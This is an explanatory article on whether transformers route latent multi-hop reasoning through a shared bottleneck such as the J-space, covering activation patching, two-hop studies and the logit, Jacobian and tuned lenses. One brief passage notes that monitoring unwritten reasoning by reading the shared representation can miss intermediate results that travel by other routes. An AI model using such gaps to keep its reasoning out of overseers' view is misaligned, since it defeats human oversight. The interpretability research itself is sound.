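# Whether shared representations in transformers act as bottlenecks for multi-step reasoning

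## What would it mean for a shared representation to be a bottleneck?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often dozens, that have the same structure but different learned weights. Some questions take more than one step to answer. To complete "The capital of the country in which Mount Fuji stands is", a person would first identify the country, Japan, and then recall its capital, Tokyo. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and "Japan" is its intermediate, the unstated item that links the two steps. A model can output "Tokyo" without first writing "Japan". If it still identifies Japan internally as a step, one part of the network has to produce that result and another part has to receive it.

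Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to find where the intermediate results of multi-step reasoning appear. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that in Anthropic's Claude models these results appear in the J-space, a small set of representations that correspond to words the model could output and that many later components can read. The J-space may be a bottleneck, a narrow passage that all silent reasoning has to go through, but that description combines several claims, and people easily mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for the rest.

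### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it predicts one token.

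Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at some positions and writing to it at another. In ordinary language models, a head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The MLP block works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a large set of neurons and adding the result back to the stream. For example, a head can carry "Japan" from one word to another, and an MLP block can turn "Mount Fuji" into "Japan" at a single position.

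What does "Japan" look like inside a vector? The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and that the activation $h$ at a given layer and position is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h \approx a_1 v_{\text{Japan}} + a_2 v_{\text{mountain}} + a_3 v_{\text{capital}} + \dots$$

Each concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and the weight on that direction gives the concept's strength. Because a component reads the stream through a linear projection, it responds to some directions and not others. A layer can therefore pass information to a later layer along directions that the components in between don't read. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream in a large model may have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate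 subspaces and never interact. Information also stays in the stream until a later component removes it.

In one sense the residual stream is already a bottleneck. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons below as there are dimensions to carry their output, and about as many neurons above that take it as input. Elhage and colleagues use the term "bottleneck activations" for this situation. But every result in a transformer passes through the residual stream by construction, whether or not any reasoning takes place, so the claim worth testing has to be about some small part of the stream.

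### Two routes for a result, and a third outside the network

Once a layer has written "Japan" at a token position, every later layer at that position can read it. An attention head in a later layer can also copy "Japan" from that position to a later one.

The model could do the two steps of the Fuji question at the same position or at different ones. It might find the country at "Fuji", after which an attention head carries "Japan" to the final word, "is", where later layers recall the capital. Or a head might carry the identity of the mountain to "is", where both steps then happen, one in a later layer than the other. Since "capital" comes before "Fuji" in the sentence, the model could even do both steps at "Fuji" and send the finished answer to "is". If the sentence were "Mount Fuji stands in a country whose capital is", the model could do this only as a guess, because the question comes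 after "Fuji". Showing that "Japan" passes through a particular representation therefore requires checking the right positions as well as the right layers.

Both routes carry information only from earlier layers to later ones. If "Japan" first appears in layer 30, only layers 31 and up can use it, at that position or any later one. If the components that recall capitals are in layer 20, they can't use it, however much room there is to store it.

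All of this is latent reasoning, which happens inside the network. In a chain of thought, the model instead writes the steps out as text, such as "Mount Fuji is in Japan. The capital of Japan is". "Japan" is then a token that enters the next forward passes at the bottom, so every layer can use it. But writing a result as a token loses detail. Later positions can still use attention to fetch internal states from earlier ones, but only into layers above the one that produced them. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Gurnee and colleagues describe this system as having unlimited serial depth but a bandwidth constraint at every token. The token is a bottleneck in the fullest sense, because it has little capacity and results have no other route back to the bottom, and no experiment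 is needed to establish this. It is much less clear whether anything comparable exists within a forward pass.

### Format, route and capacity

The weakest of the three claims is that different components write and read "Japan" in the same format, so those that recall capitals, currencies and languages can all use one representation. A researcher can test this by replacing "Japan" with "Italy" along the supposed shared direction and applying the same change to several questions. The model's answers should change to Rome, the euro and Italian. If the capital changes but the model still answers "yen", that is evidence against a common format, at least for these two questions. But the researcher may have found only part of the right direction, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

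The route claim is stronger. It is that the intermediate has to pass through the shared format on its way to the answer. Split the model's activations into the shared representation $s$ and everything else, $r$, and write $A(s, r)$ for the answer. Let $s_J$ and $r_J$ be the values that occur on the Fuji question. Let $r_I$ be the same as $r_J$, except that whatever it encodes about the country now indicates Italy. The route claim is then

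$$A(s_J, r_I) = A(s_J, r_J) = \text{Tokyo}.$$

A shared representation is a bottleneck if, when it is held fixed, changing the intermediate result elsewhere no longer changes the answer. If the answer still changes to Rome, information about the intermediate result is reaching it by a path that bypasses the shared representation.

"Holds fixed" has to mean at every layer and position where the shared representation operates, since otherwise a later layer could copy "Italy" from $r$ back into $s$. The change must also come early enough, because near the top of the network $r$ may already contain the answer, and pasting in "Rome" there does not test what happened to "Japan". The test also requires an intermediate, and a model that has memorised a direct link between Mount Fuji and Tokyo does not use "Japan" as one. The equality will rarely be exact in real networks, so experimenters report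 the share of questions on which the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this form on two-hop questions. Changing the part of the intermediate's representation outside the J-space altered some answers, but most of that effect disappeared once they held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values.

A separate claim is that the shared format has too little capacity, and that this restricts what the model can work out in a forward pass. One can test this by asking questions that require the model to represent two, four or eight countries at the same position, and measuring whether accuracy falls as the number grows. The extra items must not depend on one another, because that would lengthen the chain of reasoning, and the model might then fail for lack of layers instead of lack of capacity. It would count against the claim if accuracy held steady beyond the supposed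 limit, or if it fell by the same amount on tasks whose extra items never enter the shared representation. Finding only a few concepts in the representation at any one time does not show that its capacity is limited, because the task may have needed only a few.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A model could use a common format for countries but also send "Japan" to its capital-recalling components along private directions, so the shared format would not be a route bottleneck. If everything passed through one representation with room for hundreds of items, the route claim would hold, but capacity would not be a limit. The shared store could also be tiny but avoidable, in which case it would limit only the computations that use it.

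Someone monitoring a model's unwritten reasoning by reading the shared representation can rely on seeing every intermediate result only if the route claim holds for that reasoning and the reading method captures the whole representation. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim this much for the J-space, partly because they found tasks that the model performs without it.

### Necessary and sufficient

The tests above are all interventions, in which the researcher alters an activation during a forward pass and observes the output. An ablation removes something, for example by setting it to zero. A transplant, mostly called "activation patching" in the literature, overwrites an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that a transplant supports different conclusions depending on its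 direction. For example, the Fuji question can be paired with the same question about Mount Etna, whose answer is Rome. If copying a state from the Fuji run into the Etna run makes the model answer "Tokyo", that state was sufficient to restore the answer. If copying the Etna state into the Fuji run stops the model from answering "Tokyo", the original state was necessary to maintain the answer.

Neither result implies the other. Suppose the second question differs in both country and relation, asking for the currency of the country where Mount Etna stands. Transplanting only "Japan" into that run yields "yen", so "Japan" is not sufficient for "Tokyo", even though it may be necessary in the Fuji run. The model needs both the country and the relation, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an AND gate. They also describe an OR gate, which would apply if the model held "Japan" in two places and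 either one were enough. Overwriting one of them would then change nothing, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in real models when one attention head is ablated. Backup heads can take over part of its function, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

The main concern in testing for a route bottleneck is an OR gate, where either the shared copy of a concept or another copy would be enough to produce the answer. A swap exchanges the strengths of two concept directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If a swap changes the answer from "Tokyo" to "Rome", the model uses the shared representation, and the shared copy of the country overrides any other copy that still indicates Japan. But those other copies might still have worked on their own.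 Testing the route claim requires changing the other copies while keeping the shared one fixed.

An activation carries many things at once, so ablation can remove more than intended, even though it seems the more direct way to show what the model cannot do without. Setting part of an activation to zero may remove "Japan", but perhaps also the fact that the question is about capitals, or that the text is in English. A transplant from a closely matched question changes one of these and keeps the others, and according to Heimersheim and Nanda it also tends to leave the network in a less unnatural state. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats no single intervention as strong evidence for a mechanism. Its standard is a pattern of results in which a transplant restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement mechanism preserves it, and the effect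 carries over to examples not used to find it.

Even a clean transplant doesn't show which step of the reasoning the transplanted state held. If the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "Rome", the state may have contained "Italy", from which later layers worked out the capital, or it may equally have contained "Rome". He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, call the first case recombination, because the receiving component combines the message with knowledge it stores, and the second case relay. The channel carries an intermediate result only in recombination.

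### Global workspace theory and networks built on it

The idea of a limited store shared by many processes comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. In Dehaene's (2026) summary, from a lecture at the Collège de France, specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces or finding one's way work in parallel. At any moment, only one coalition of them sends its output to the workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts information to all the others. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed a neural version of the theory, in which the workspace consists of widely distributed neurons with long-range connections. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*,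 argued that much processing happens without consciousness, but that holding on to information and combining operations in new ways require it.

Global workspace theory combines a shared format, a shared route and limited capacity, which may be why discussions of language models tend to combine them too. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines the workspace as a common representational space of fixed capacity in which modules share information. A trained transformer that has one of these properties need not have the others. The question about transformers also does not depend on whether the theory is right about consciousness.

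Engineers can also build the whole package in. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, did so for transformers, among other designs. They took out the step in which every position attends to every other and put in a small set of memory slots. At each stage the slots take in information from the positions by a weighted average:

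$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}\,(R\tilde{W}^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right) R\,\tilde{W}^v$$

Here $M$ holds the contents of the slots, $R$ the current states of all positions, and $\tilde{Q}$ the slots' queries; $\tilde{W}^e$ and $\tilde{W}^v$ are learned matrices, and $d_e$ is a scaling constant. The softmax makes the weights for each slot sum to one, so a position can gain influence over a slot only if others lose it. In a stricter variant, only the few highest-scoring positions can write to the slots. Every position then reads the slots and adds the result to its own state. Goyal and colleagues argue that the tight limit is useful because it pushes the modules to specialise and requires them to develop a common language.

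In this network, messages between positions share a format and must pass through the slots, which have limited room. But each position also keeps its own state from one stage to the next, so a model that did both steps of the Fuji question at a single position would not need to send "Japan" through the slots.

He and Wu found a bypass of this kind in their own workspace network. They trained models with four modules that exchange information through a broadcast, but let one module read all the facts. Two such models correctly answered every held-out question, half of which needed two facts, but the module with all the facts was doing both steps by itself. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, and replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of the 2,048 outputs.

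In another pair of models, the facts were divided between two modules, which had a second connection alongside the workspace. The modules used the workspace but rarely needed it to produce the right answer. Zeroing it reduced the number of correct answers by 22 out of 512 in one model and 6 out of 512 in the other. A transplanted message changed 76 and 134 outputs, respectively, to the answer that follows from combining the new message with the receiving module's own facts, while random noise of matched size did so in only 3 and 2 cases.

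## Do models work through an unstated intermediate step?

A model may answer "Tokyo" to the Mount Fuji question without working out "Japan", because Mount Fuji and Tokyo appear together in many texts. If models usually answer two-hop questions this way, there is no intermediate result to pass through a bottleneck.

This is hard to rule out. Researchers can look inside the model for signs of "Japan", but those signs may have no influence on the answer. They can also write questions that a model could hardly answer without the intermediate, but they can't tell from a correct answer where in the network the intermediate was.

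### Recall of the intermediate, and its use

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for both steps inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate is Stevie Wonder, and measured separately whether the model recalls him and whether it uses that information to complete the prompt.

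To measure recall, they took the residual stream at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token scores, as if the model had no further layers. The recall score is the log-probability that this gives to the first token of the intermediate's name:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^l = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the model's final matrix. The score means little by itself because some names are likely in any context, so Yang and colleagues compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer pointed to the same intermediate answer. In the Stevie Wonder example, they either replaced the song with "Thriller" or changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Chance would give the original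 prompt the higher score 50% of the time. When they changed the song, the original scored higher at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When they changed the relation, it did so for 63% and 76%.

The 71% figure comes from the last layer, which weakens it as evidence for a reasoning step. The recall score there is the model's prediction that "Stevie" comes next after "the singer of 'Superstition'", and no later layer can use it. The 63% figure comes from about two-thirds of the way up the network, where later layers could still use the result.

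To measure use, Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They didn't score the answers as right or wrong, because a model that is mistaken about Stevie Wonder's mother could still reach the same mistaken name in two steps. They then nudged the activation in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

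$$\hat{x}^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}(x^l),$$

and checked whether the two sets of predictions began to move closer together as $\alpha$ rose from zero. At the best layer they did so for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest, against 50% by chance. This counts only the direction of the change, so a barely measurable shift counts as much as a large one. It does not mean that 64% of the answers depended on Stevie Wonder.

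In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts, against 25% by chance. Multiplying the separate rates gives about 45%, so the joint result is roughly what one would expect if recall and use were independent. This comparison is rough because the peaks fall in different layers. Results also varied widely by type of prompt. Yang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and found up to 12 types in which both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts. That threshold is 80% squared, which is why the paper's abstract refers to a pathway used in more than 80% of prompts.

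Yang and colleagues suggest that the training data, the training objective or the architecture may explain why recall improved with model size while use did not, but they didn't test any of these. Their method may also be part of the reason. They altered one layer at one position, which would have less effect if larger models spread the intermediate over more layers. They also made the change along the direction that makes the model output "Stevie", which may not be the direction that later layers use to retrieve his mother.

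The intermediate answer may instead appear above the layers that hold the next fact, too late for the model to use it. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports evidence consistent with this explanation, since transformers seem to have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not when they write out a chain of thought. A model that stored a fact about Stevie Wonder's mother only in its lower layers could answer a question that named him. If it first had to work out that he was the singer in question, it would have no copy of the fact in the later layers, where it needed one.

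### Right answers without the step

Interpretability researchers call it a shortcut when a model gets a multi-step question right without working through the steps. The model may have memorised the combined fact, or it may have learned only that two names often occur near each other. It can also guess from part of the question. Asked for the official language of the country where someone named Hiroshi Tanaka was born, a model could answer "Japanese" from the name alone, even if it had learned nothing about him.

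Test makers can exclude many of these cases by dropping questions whose subject and answer occur together in the training text, as well as questions that the model still gets right when the subject is deleted. They should also check that the model knows each fact separately, since it may fail only because it doesn't know one of them. Even after the first filter, it is hard to be sure that a model has never read the combined fact, because training sets are enormous and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

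In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

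The models learned the individual facts and could mostly combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was no better than chance. For the two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could inspect, the correct city was about as likely as a random city from another chain, so there was no sign of even partial success.

Storage in the wrong order does not seem to explain this. If facts were stored in random layers, the first would still lie below the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though this training also harmed the model's recall of single facts. In another experiment, they rewarded the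 model for representing the spouse at layer 10 of 32, at the point in the question where the description of the spouse ends, but this also failed. Representing the intermediate step is apparently not enough if the part of the model that stores the next fact cannot use it.

But the same models succeeded when one of the two facts was real. After training on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?" The model had learned who created Python long before it learned anything about Kevin, and no text connects this Kevin with Python's creator, so Python is the only link between the two facts. Models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

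This is the best evidence that the step exists. It also bears on the claim of a common format, because the model learned to look up Python's creator from ordinary text containing the word "Python" and could then use that knowledge when it had only recalled "Python". The failure with two invented facts shows that this doesn't happen automatically for every fact a model knows. Balesni and colleagues conclude that experimenters can mistake shortcuts for reasoning, or mistake the side effects of an artificial training set for a limit of the model.

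More recent models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions whose intermediate answer is often a number, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and probably few texts mention the two together. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions their scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and no model did clearly better than chance on four hops.

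The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround, but there is a small chance that the model still did some reasoning in text he could not see. Both Gemini and Opus 4 got their best scores when the question was followed by meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score was 46% and Opus 4's was 17%. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute before it has to answer, so an experimenter who examines only the last word of the question could miss where the computation happens.

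These results don't contradict the flat trend that Yang and colleagues found for the second step, because the newer models differ from LLaMA-2 in training as well as size. Greenblatt also tested only the models' answers, not their internal states. The number of steps in a question isn't always obvious, either. Greenblatt points out that "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. A question about his birthday would then take one lookup instead of two.

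### Answers that become readable before the intermediate

If a model works through the steps of a four-hop question in order, the first intermediate result should appear in some layer, the second in a higher layer, and so on up to the answer. An answer already present in layer 4 cannot have come from an intermediate result that first appears in layer 6.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on two fairly small models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops. They used only questions that the model got right and whose component facts it also knew. To read the model's internal states, they used Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe them. They copied the activation at one token and layer and pasted it over a placeholder at the end of another prompt, after a few examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle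 East". The model then described what the pasted activation represented. If the description mentioned an intermediate, they counted it as readable at that layer.

They did this at the last token of the subject ("Fuji" in the earlier example) and at the last token of the whole question. In Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the question earlier and earlier as the number of hops increased:

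| Hops | First intermediate readable, at the subject (average layer) | Final answer readable, at the end of the question (average layer) | Questions where the answer was readable before the first intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the answer comes before the first intermediate only on four-hop questions. The gap is 1.4 layers, but it shrinks to 0.8 or 0.2 depending on which of two methods Liu and colleagues use to discard most of the noisier descriptions. In GPT-J the average order never reverses. The figures for individual questions are more striking, but they cover only questions where both items were readable at some layer (116 of 275 for four hops). They also show the reversed order on 37% of two-hop questions, although Liu and colleagues describe two-hop questions as free of the effect. Either the strict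 account already fails for many two-hop questions, or much of the 37% is reading error, in which case some of the 70% probably is too.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a model follows several paths to an answer at once. In their account, lower layers recall many facts that the text so far makes likely, including facts about later steps, and attention in higher layers picks out what is relevant to the answer. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over paths $\pi$:

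$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One path to the answer goes through every intermediate step in turn. Another recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question, which Liu and colleagues compare to an intuition. On this account, a model takes a shortcut when the direct path determines the answer, and the orderly sequence that earlier studies saw in two-hop questions is only the most likely path. The account is plausible, but the experiments do not estimate how much weight each path has, so it could fit nearly any order in which the intermediates and the answer appear.

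### Readable and used

A readable answer in layer 4 would count against step-by-step reasoning only if the answer was really there and the model went on to use it. Patchscopes leaves some doubt about whether it was there, because the pasted activation passes through further layers that can add information. If the activation contained only "Mount Fuji", the model could still describe it as a mountain in Japan, and "Japan" would count as readable before the original run had computed it. A description may also leave out an intermediate that is present, making it seem to arrive later than it did.

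Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information in an activation. Even a perfect readout cannot, because an activation can contain information that no later component reads or that has too little effect to change the output. For example, a layer that recalls everything associated with Mount Fuji will recall many facts that are irrelevant to the question.

Liu and colleagues ran such an intervention. They added random noise to the subject's embedding in one run, then copied single activations from that run into a normal one and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In Llama 3, copying activations at the last tokens of the question lowered the probability much less than copying them at the subject. The answer becomes readable early at the end of four-hop questions in this model, but that early answer appears to contribute little. In GPT-J, copying lower-layer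 activations at the last tokens lowered the probability more than copying activations at the subject, and more so with more hops, even though the answer does not on average become readable before the first intermediate. How early the answer becomes readable is therefore a poor indicator of how much it contributes to the output in these two models.

The intervention removes everything in the activation that depends on the subject, not just the prematurely recalled answer, so the harm in GPT-J could come from losing an intermediate result. In Llama 3, later layers may have retrieved the missing information again from the undamaged subject token, which would make the last tokens look less important than they are. Liu and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis that the early answer is an intuition-like signal.

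### From one fact to the next

Models form and use unstated intermediate steps at least sometimes. The Kevin question is hard to explain otherwise, and Greenblatt's results suggest that newer models can do something similar with a wide range of real facts. It's much less clear how often they do this on ordinary questions, where a shortcut may be available. Models also often fail even when they know all the facts they need. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that, when Llama 3 knew the component facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of those with three or four hops.

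The answers would be the same whether the model carried "Python" in a shared format or along private directions, so they can't identify the route. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing a particular format, by nudging the model along the direction tied to the intermediate's name in the output vocabulary. The nudge had some effect on later predictions, but it left any other copies of the intermediate in place, so it cannot settle which route the model used.

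Some models have a channel built for intermediate results, but it need not carry everything used in the calculation. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step? (2026)* examines CODI, a model trained to reason through internal "thoughts" instead of written ones, on arithmetic tasks in which each step updates a running result. On tasks of two or three steps, the model built the intermediate results in this channel, but the last number in the problem often reached the answer without passing through it. That number is used only in the final step, so it didn't need to enter the channel earlier. An experimenter could easily mistake its direct path for evidence that the intermediate result had also bypassed the channel.

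## How can the contents of shared representations be read?

To test whether "Japan" passes through a shared representation, a researcher first needs to know which direction in the residual stream corresponds to "Japan". One option is to fit a detector to texts about Japan, but this finds only concepts the researcher thought of in advance. A lens instead translates an activation from the middle of the network into the model's vocabulary, so every token in that vocabulary gets a direction.

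The simplest method is the logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist. Yang and colleagues used it to score recall of Stevie Wonder. It applies the model's final matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The method works if "Japan" has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the final layer. This is roughly true in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream. In earlier layers, the model may encode "Japan" along a different direction, and the logit lens then often returns unrelated word fragments.

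### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct for this change of direction. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and attention heads carry some of the effect to later positions. By the top of the network, the change has shifted the final vector at position $t$ and at the positions after it. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift at each such position $t'$ is proportional to it:

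$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction stands for a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can compute these derivatives without anyone having to change the earlier vector by hand.

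So far the matrix describes one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one square matrix per layer, which they compute once and can then use on any input. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final steps:

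$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This scores every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens are the reading. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes general effects with effects specific to that text. In the Mount Fuji question, strengthening "Japan" also makes "Tokyo" more likely, since the question asks for a capital. In a text about money, the same change would make "yen" more likely. Suppose that in each of four texts, strengthening "Japan" raises the score of "Japan" by 1 and the score of one other word by 1, and that this other word is different in each text. After averaging, the effect on "Japan" is still 1, but the effect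 on each of the other words is only 0.25. The average mostly reflects a general tendency to output "Japan", now or later, because the context-specific effects largely average out.

Averaging across contexts also limits what the lens can find. If a model carried an intermediate result along a direction that affected a different word in every context, no word would stand out in the average. The lens therefore searches for concepts the model is ready to output as words. Its construction does not guarantee that many components read those concepts.

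### A reading worked by hand

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "Japan", (0, 1) for "capital" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Tokyo". Suppose the layers above $\ell$ on average exchange the two coordinates:

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

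Without normalisation, the Jacobian lens scores "Japan" at 4, "Tokyo" at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and "capital" at 1. The softmax turns these scores into 67%, 30% and 3%. The logit lens skips $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly to (1, 4), which scores "capital" at 4, "Tokyo" at 3.8 and "Japan" at 1. It ranks the intermediate, "Japan", last because it reads the activation in the wrong coordinates.

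One can also calculate the scores by multiplying $W_U$ and $J_\ell$ first. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the lens vector for one token, and it is a direction at layer $\ell$. In this example, the lens vectors are $v_{\text{Japan}} = (0, 1)$, $v_{\text{capital}} = (1, 0)$ and $v_{\text{Tokyo}} = (0.8, 0.6)$. A token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation, so the score for "Tokyo" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, as before. Experimenters change these vectors when they swap one concept for another.

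"Tokyo" scores well in this example even though the activation need not contain it. Its vector overlaps with that of "Japan", so an activation with a strong "Japan" component also scores highly on "Tokyo". A ranked list of tokens can therefore exaggerate how many concepts are present.

### J-space

To get a less redundant inventory, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small number of lens vectors that add up to something close to the activation:

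$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad a_i \ge 0$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen tokens and $k$ is the maximum number allowed. The weights $a_i$ can't be negative, so the decomposition can add concepts but not subtract them. The J-space at a layer is the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. Finding the exact nearest point would mean trying every combination of tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with the gradient pursuit algorithm.

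In the small example with $k = 1$, the best single vector is "Japan" with weight 4, which gives the J-space component (0, 4) and leaves (1, 0). With $k = 2$, adding "capital" with weight 1 reproduces the activation exactly. This decomposition omits "Tokyo", even though it is second in the ranked list. However, 3.25 times "Japan" plus 1.25 times "Tokyo" also gives exactly (1, 4). The activation has several decompositions because there are three vectors in only two dimensions, and the one the algorithm chooses may not be the one the model uses.

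Real models have the same surplus on a larger scale, with more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream. The lens vectors typically span the whole stream, so if $k$ were unlimited and weights could be negative, every activation would be a combination of them. If the J-space were an ordinary subspace, it would therefore be the entire stream, and the term would not distinguish any part of it. The J-space is a small part of the stream only because the number of vectors in each combination is limited.

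The example also shows that the J-space is not a subspace. With $k = 1$, it consists of three rays from zero, one along each lens vector. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but (0, 4) and (1, 0) lie on these rays and their sum, (1, 4), does not. For larger $k$, the J-space is the union of cones with up to $k$ dimensions, one for each choice of $k$ tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to at most 25, about the number of lens vectors they found meaningfully active at once, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. This choice affects the route test, which holds the shared representation $s$ fixed and changes the remainder $r$. A larger $k$ moves part of $r$ into $s$, so the strength of the evidence for a bottleneck may depend on $k$.

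### Why the tuned lens shows the answer early

The tuned lens also fits a map for each layer, but trains it as a predictor. It replaces $J_\ell h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, and adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training favours maps that predict the results of computations the model has not yet done. For example, if an activation indicates only that the answer will be a colour, the lens matches the final prediction best by outputting the most likely colour.

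Gurnee and colleagues compare the three lenses on a question whose intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". They give layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Map from the layer to the output | Reading on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the final prediction | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
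| Jacobian lens | Average of measured derivatives | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

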